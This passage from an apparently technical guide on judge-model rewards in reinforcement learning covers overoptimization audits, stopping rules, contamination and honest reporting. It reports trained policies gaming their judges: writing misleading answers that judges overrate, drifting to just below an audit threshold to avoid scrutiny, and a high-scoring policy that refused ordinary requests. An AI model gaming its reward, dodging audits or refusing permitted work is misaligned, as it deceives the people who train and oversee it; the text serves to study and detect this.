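$$1 - \frac{0.60 - 0.54}{0.80 - 0.55} = 0.76$$

An index of 0 would mean the whole gain was real, and an index above 1 would mean quality had fallen. With 100 different questions per audit, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3. In their runs, the index reached 0.41 to 0.66 by step 600. In one run it rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600, because the gold score stopped improving while the reward kept rising.

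A judge that overrates all answers equally can still rank them, so a large gap alone doesn't mean the team must stop. To check whether its judge overrates equally, the team can compare the rewards of right and wrong answers in the audit. Both step-400 rows below are consistent with the totals above.

| | Mean reward of right answers | Mean reward of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | 0.75 | 0.32 |
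| Step 400, generous to all answers | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Step 400, no longer telling them apart | 0.82 | 0.77 |

In the second row, the judge still separates good answers from bad ones, and training can reasonably continue with closer monitoring. In the third row, most of the useful signal is gone. The comparison is more reliable if the audit includes several answers to each question, because otherwise a judge could appear to separate right answers from wrong ones just by scoring answers to easy questions higher.

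The stopping rule has to account for repeated audits. If the team audits ten times and stops whenever the gap exceeds its expected value by two standard errors, it has about a 20% chance of stopping a healthy run. Requiring three standard errors lowers that chance to just over 1%, but with 100 answers the gap must then reach about 15 points to trigger the rule. A sensible compromise is to check 300 more answers when the gap exceeds its expected value by two standard errors, and to stop the run if the gap in the combined sample exceeds it by more than three.

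### How often to audit

A judge reward can start to fail early or late in a run, so the team should space its audits evenly throughout. Auditing 25 answers every 25 steps takes the same amount of work as auditing 100 answers every 100 steps, but it will reveal a sudden change sooner. The team can pool the last four audits when it needs a precise estimate.

Wang and colleagues provide some experimental evidence on frequency, although their audits served another purpose. They fed the results back into the training reward. Each response had a probability $p$ of an audit, and an audited response received

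$$R = z_g - F\max(0,\; z_p - z_g - \tau)$$

instead of its usual reward $z_p$. Here $z_g$ is the gold score, $\tau$ is the amount of overrating that goes unpunished, and $F$ sets the size of the fine. The researchers varied $p$ while keeping $pF$ constant, so rarer audits carried proportionally larger fines.

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with severe fines, which did little better than no audits. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% increased the trained policy's win rate by about 4 points. Random audits were as effective per audit as those aimed at suspicious responses. With the aimed audits, slightly more responses than expected fell just below the audit threshold, an early sign that the policy was learning to avoid audits.

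These results favor frequent, random audits, but people couldn't do them at this scale. The main experiment uses 512 responses per step, so auditing 2% of them means about 10 audits per step, and auditing 20% means about 100. The auditor would have to be a program or a stronger model. Once its scores affect the reward, the policy can learn to exploit it too, so the team needs a separate evaluator to measure quality.

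### Choosing a remedy

Recalibrating the judge takes little effort but is often the wrong response, because a correction based only on the score still gives the same reward to misleading and sound answers that the judge scored equally. Recalibration suits the problem in the second row of the audit table above if the size of the scores matters, but it would do almost nothing for the problem in the third.

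The evidence conflicts on whether a stronger KL penalty prevents the decline. It didn't in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. In those by Wang and colleagues, the gold score ended 0.067 standard deviations below its peak with a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.001$) and at most 0.007 below with stronger ones (0.01 and 0.05). Those were single runs, and the two studies used different rewards, so the same $\beta$ doesn't necessarily restrain the policy equally in both. A penalty will probably slow the policy's drift and leave more time for audits, but not correct the judge's errors.

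When quality rises and then falls during training, early stopping is the most dependable way to limit the damage, provided that the team saves checkpoints often and picks one by audited quality. It is only as reliable as the evaluator used to pick the checkpoint. In the runs with reasoning judges, the gold score was highest near the end, so choosing a checkpoint by that score would have selected a policy that refused ordinary requests.

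Liu and colleagues suggest combining several judges as a defense but did not test it. Their results give some reason to doubt that it would work, because responses that fooled a small Qwen judge also fooled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so averaging the three would not have exposed the trick. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier findings that reward models with the same pretraining tend to make the same errors. Combining a judge with a program that tests something real, as in *CogEvol*, has better support.

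A team should replace or retrain the judge when it no longer separates good answers from bad ones. A larger judge may only postpone the problem. It helps more to label the responses that the old judge overrated and fine-tune the judge on them, or to add an instruction or program that catches the specific flaw. The team should then test the new judge on those responses and on others not used for the repair, and restart policy training from a checkpoint saved before the flaw appeared. The policy at the latest checkpoint already writes misleading answers, and if every response in a group has the same flaw, even an accurate judge has no better response to reward.

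## What can be claimed about a reward, and on what evidence

A team that reports after a run that its reward worked could mean anything from "the judge agreed with our labels" to "people prefer the new model's answers", and evidence for one of these claims may give little support to another.

### Six claims, from weakest to strongest

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The reward agrees with the labels on this dataset | Accuracy on held-out prompts, with a margin of error and a statement of who or what produced the labels |
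| It beats named proxies | The proxies' results on the same items, with a paired test |
| Its probabilities are calibrated on this dataset | Labels on single answers, and a better Brier score than a constant gets |
| It stays calibrated on-policy | New labels on the policy's own answers at several points in the run |
| Training on it improves the policy | Repeated runs, the controls from the pilot, and a gold evaluator unrelated to the judge |
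| People would recognize the improvement | Blind comparisons on new prompts by people like the intended users |

Each claim in the table needs its own evidence, because a claim lower in the table doesn't imply the ones above it. For example, the policies rewarded for the probability that their outputs would pass as the judge's own work improved, even though that probability was a very poor estimate of correctness.

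*RewardBench 2* tested how well a reward model's agreement with labels predicts the result of training. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers the models picked as the best of 16. The researchers also used 17 reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimization. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies, and some of the highest scorers did badly because they came from a different model lineage than the policy. A higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will train a better policy.

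Papers often claim more in the abstract than in the results. Agnihotri and Kapoor did a lot to prevent this. They fixed six hypotheses before the training runs and list the best evidence for and against each. Even so, their abstract describes a reward calibrated with about a hundred labels. The hundred-label results come from tests on fixed data, while the reward in the training runs used 1,024 labels. Their conclusion presents the method as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without an answer key, but they tested it only on mathematics problems that have one.

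### Choosing and reporting on the same data

Suppose a team tries 20 judge prompts on 200 labeled items and reports the accuracy of the best. Suppose also that every prompt is truly right 70% of the time and that their errors are independent. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} = 0.032$$

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winning prompt will therefore score about $0.70 + 1.87 \times 0.032 = 0.76$. The usual 95% interval around 76% runs from 70.1% to 81.9%, which just excludes the true 70%.

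This error can reverse a decision. If a reward model's true accuracy is 73% and the team tests it only once, the chosen prompt will look about 3 points better than the reward model when the prompt is actually 3 points worse.

The winning prompt would score 70% on average on 200 new items, so a fresh test set removes the bias. Choosing the prompt on 2,500 items instead of 200 reduces the expected inflation from about 6 points to 1.7. Real prompts for the same judge tend to fail on the same items, which also reduces the inflation. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation on 200 items is about 3 points.

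The fresh set works only if the team uses it once. If the team looks at the result, rewrites the prompt and tests again, it is using the test set to select the prompt. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, treats repeated queries to one held-out set as a form of contamination.

Small amounts of selection are common even in careful work. RewardBench 2 tried two ways of prompting each judge and reported the better result, while reward models could be scored in only one way. This probably favors the judges by less than a point, which matters only in a close comparison. The paper discloses the choice, so readers can allow for it.

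### Weak baselines, best checkpoints and single runs

Almost any reward can look good if the trained model is compared only with the untrained one. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base against the same medical rubrics with five different judges. The untrained model scored 0.257 on the English part of HealthBench, and the five trained policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339. All five improved on the untrained model, but the worst scored below the 0.307 of Qwen3-4B, a publicly available version that Qwen's developers had already trained to follow instructions.

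The choice of judge alone changed the result by 4.3 points, more than the 3.9-point gain from the worst judge. A claim that "judge rewards" improve a policy by some amount is therefore too general. The team should name the exact judge, its version and its prompt.

Reporting only the best checkpoint inflates a result, just as reporting only the best prompt does. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) evaluated each policy on 200 held-out problems at 20 to 25 points during training. The largest gain in any single run was 8.5 percentage points. After averaging over repeated runs, the largest gain was 3.7 points, about one standard error, and this was still the highest of many evaluations. Yet one judge's acceptance rate on held-out answers had risen from 57% to 91%. A team that reported only the judge's verdicts, or only the best checkpoint of the best run, would have reported that the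 training succeeded.

How a team samples answers can also change what it can claim. Two policies in that study gained 13 and 23 points when they sampled answers at random from their full distributions. When they always chose the most likely next token, the gains were 0.4 and 3.5 points, and both intervals included zero. Training had made the random samples more like the answers to which the policy already gave the highest probability. This helps anyone who samples at random, but it isn't evidence that the policy can solve more problems.

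### Training and testing with related judges

A high score from the judge that supplied the reward shows only that training raised the reward. Quality can fall while the reward rises, as in the overoptimization experiments by Liu and colleagues.

A different judge helps less if it is related to the first. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, distinguish three kinds of relation: the two are the same model, one is derived from the other, or both belong to the same family. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned copies against one another.

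Their leakage score measures how much each judge favors its own student. If two students each win 60% of comparisons under their own teacher and 40% under the other's, the score is 20%. Averaged over two benchmarks, the results were:

| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
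| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect was large for two pairs and absent for the third, so a team can't account for it by applying the same correction to every score. These student models were trained by supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning against a judge directly rewards outputs the judge scores highly, so it could plausibly produce at least as much bias.

The problem also arises when one model both supplies the labels and grades the outcome, as GPT-4o did for Xie and colleagues. GPT-4o's scores support only the claim that the policies improved by its own standard.

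If a team has to use related judges, it can check the evaluator against human ratings. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used language-model judges for both the reward and the evaluation. Three of the researchers rated 150 responses for harm without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. The judge agreed with the human ratings almost as well as the raters agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.786 against 0.807). The judge also seemed to rate some kinds of response as less harmful than people did, so the researchers used its scores only to track changes during training, not to make claims about absolute levels of harm.

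### Overlap between training data and benchmarks

A reward model's benchmark score is less informative if its training data contain the benchmark's prompts. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe a well-documented case in *Skywork-Reward*. They trained two reward models on about 80,000 preference pairs, and the larger one topped the RewardBench leaderboard. The benchmark's maintainers then told them that about 5,000 of the training prompts might overlap with the test set. The maintainers suspected that the model that generated those prompts had been trained on the test prompts.

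A program that searches for long word sequences shared with the benchmark flagged 5,402 prompts. The Skywork team removed the matching pairs from the main source, which left 445 flagged prompts, and retrained both models. The scores rose slightly, from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger. The overlap had evidently not inflated the original scores, but the team had to retrain the models to find this out. One possible reason is that the removed pairs reflected different preferences from the benchmark's.

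The same search found 15,349 flagged prompts in Preference 700K and 2,394 in Nectar, two datasets used to train many other models on the leaderboard. The Skywork team also raised its larger model's score to 96.8 by further filtering its data. The team held back the improved models, partly because it could not tell whether the higher scores reflected a better reward or overfitting to the benchmark.

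RewardBench 2 uses new material to address the overlap. About 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased questions that people asked chatbots, and the developers checked all the prompts for overlap with 20 common evaluations. Leading reward models score 20 or more points lower on it than on the original. This drop doesn't measure contamination, because the new benchmark is also harder and mostly requires models to pick the best of four answers instead of the better of two. Its prompts are now public, so future training data may include them.

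Overlap between training data and benchmarks can also affect the tests of the trained policy. Lambert lists several cases that developers found in open datasets, including overlap between UltraFeedback and TruthfulQA and between NuminaMath and MATH. A good report states how the team searched for overlap and what it removed. For example, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a comparison of 12,999 training prompts with five benchmarks, gives the matching rules, and reports that 27 prompts were removed. Such searches miss paraphrases and can't detect overlap with the policy's original training data. To reduce that risk, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used only benchmarks released no more than a month before its base model.

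### When "human preference" means agreement with a model

The word "preference" often leaves unclear who or what made the choice. People labeled only 17% of the pairs in the first Skywork dataset, and GPT-4 or another reward model labeled the rest. *RewardBench* (2024), which served as the test, acknowledges that human preference data was lacking for most of the benchmark, and that the pairs were built by semi-automatic methods and then checked by hand. A score of 94 on it is an achievement, but does not mean 94% agreement with human preferences.

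*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) shows the difference in a comparison of many public preference datasets used to train reward models. A reward model trained on the Infinity-Preference dataset scored 88.1% on RewardBench but only 62.8% on a test of human choices. One trained on 100,000 human votes from a chatbot comparison site scored 74.5% and 69.4%. The second model had an advantage on the human test, which draws on votes from the same site. Even so, someone choosing between the two datasets by RewardBench score would have picked the one that produced worse predictions of human choices.

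The team can avoid this by naming the source of every label, as in "agreed with GPT-4o", "agreed with our support staff" or "agreed with paying users". The three sources could label the same answers quite differently.

### Correcting a judge's estimate with a few human labels

Suppose the team wants to report how many of its trained policy's answers are correct. Staff can check 200, while a judge model can check 1,000 or more but makes mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains how to combine the two sets of checks, using a correction that epidemiologists developed in 1978 for imperfect medical tests.

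Let $q_1$ be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a share $\theta$ of the answers is right, the judge accepts a share

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected estimate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For example, the judge accepts 660 of 1,000 answers. Staff label another 200, of which 100 are right and 100 are wrong. The judge accepts 90 of the right ones and rejects 70 of the wrong ones, so $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$. The corrected accuracy is $(0.66 + 0.7 - 1)/0.6 = 0.60$. The judge's acceptance rate of 66% was 6 percentage points above this because it wrongly accepted more answers than it wrongly rejected.

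The margin of error has to include the uncertainty in $q_0$ and $q_1$:

$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers the judge scored, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of wrong and right answers that staff labeled. Here it gives about 10 points, for an interval of 50% to 70%. (Lee and colleagues add small adjustments that barely change this example.) The uncorrected interval, 63% to 69%, is much narrower but misses the corrected figure.

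The judge hasn't saved any work in this case. If staff had checked 200 random answers without it, the margin would have been 6.8 points. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be right about 85% of the time before this correction can beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

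A second method makes better use of a mediocre judge. PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts from the staff's own figure and adjusts it:

$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{labeled}})$$

Here $\bar y$ is the share of staff-labeled answers that are right, $p_{\text{labeled}}$ is the judge's acceptance rate on those same answers, and $p_{\text{all}}$ is its acceptance rate on the larger set. The weight $\lambda$ is smaller for less accurate judges. Suppose staff label 200 random answers and find 58% right, and the judge accepts 64% of those 200 but 66% of the larger set. The 200 were probably slightly worse than average, so the estimate should be higher than 58%. With $\lambda = 0.64$, it becomes $58 + 0.64 \times 2 = 59.3\%$. For a judge with the error rates above, the margin is about 5.6 points.

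### Comparing the policy before and after training

The 1978 correction assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, which is risky when the policy has been trained against that judge. Suppose accuracy is 55% both before and after training, but the policy has learned to write more convincing wrong answers, so the judge now rejects 50% of them instead of 70%. The judge's acceptance rate rises from 63% to 72%. Correcting both figures with the old error rates gives 55% and 70%, which increases the false gain from 9 points to 15.

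*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same failure on real data. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. Both intervals excluded zero. The judge barely separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did much better with Qwen's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

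Fiedler recommends reporting $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ for each model with an interval. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. If it is low, or differs clearly between the two models, the researcher should weaken the claim instead of searching for the correction that gives the best result. The team would therefore need to label answers from both the starting policy and the trained one, ideally to the same questions.

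### An example of restrained reporting

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on questions drawn from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, scored each answer against a rubric and could see the source passage, but the policy could not. On held-out questions, the average score was 26.1% for the starting model, 41.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 71.7% after GRPO.

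The researchers describe the near-tripling as a gain in "held-out rubric reward" rather than in answer quality. They point out that the same judge scored the training and test answers, so they can't rule out that the policy learned to exploit the judge. They had not measured the judge's agreement with people or with other judges, and therefore "avoid treating judge reliability as a settled empirical result". They also state that they did one run, without confidence intervals, and chose the checkpoint by its held-out reward.

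The evidence that the policy itself improved comes from tests that don't use the judge. Accuracy rose from 25.2% to 33.9% on GPQA Main, a set of hard science questions, and by 0.9 and 2.8 points on two mathematics benchmarks. The GPQA gain is encouraging, but the questions have four options and the starting model did no better than guessing, so some of the gain may have come from answering in the expected format. Training with a random reward and testing the supervised model on the same questions would have helped to check this.

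One comparison in the paper is less careful. A chart shows the trained model outscoring several larger ones under the same judge, although the researchers had trained only their own model to score well with that judge.

### Reporting that the reward model lost

The team in the running example could describe its decision like this, with invented results for the later steps:

> We fitted a reward model to 2,500 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 pairs from different prompts. It matched our staff's choice on 58% of the test pairs, while picking the longer answer matched on 59% (difference −1 point, 95% interval −6.2 to 4.2). We had decided beforehand that a lead of less than 5 points would not justify using the reward model. We then tried 20 prompts for an open-weight judge on the 2,500 pairs and tested the best one once on the 500 test pairs, where it matched our staff on 70% (11 points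 more than length, interval 5.5 to 16.5). We trained three policies on the judge's probability of "correct" and three on the same scores shuffled within each group. We compared them at a training step fixed in advance, using staff who did not know which policy wrote which answer. They preferred the judge-trained policies to the shuffled-score policies in 56% of 600 comparisons (interval 52% to 60%, not counting variation between runs). The three runs scored 53%, 56% and 59%. We did not train a policy on the reward model, so we cannot say that the judge is the better reward. Our staff's preferences may also differ from our users'.

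The paragraph gives the number of prompts the team tried and reports the judge's agreement with staff separately from the effect of training. It also states that the most relevant comparison is missing. Readers who disagree with the 5-point threshold can apply a different one to the interval.

Teams have little incentive to publish the first half of such a paragraph, since the reward model was not used in the final system. But if they leave it out, the published record will make reward models look better than they are. Suppose 20 teams each test a reward model that is exactly as accurate as the length rule, and a team publishes only if its reward model wins by a statistically significant margin. There is about a 40% chance that at least one team will publish a false win, while the other results go unpublished.

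Failed comparisons are also useful as data. Detecting a 3-point lead over a length baseline takes roughly 3,000 test pairs, which few teams can spare. Someone could combine the results of six teams with 500 pairs each, but only if their tasks are similar enough and all six publish their counts, including the teams whose reward models lost.
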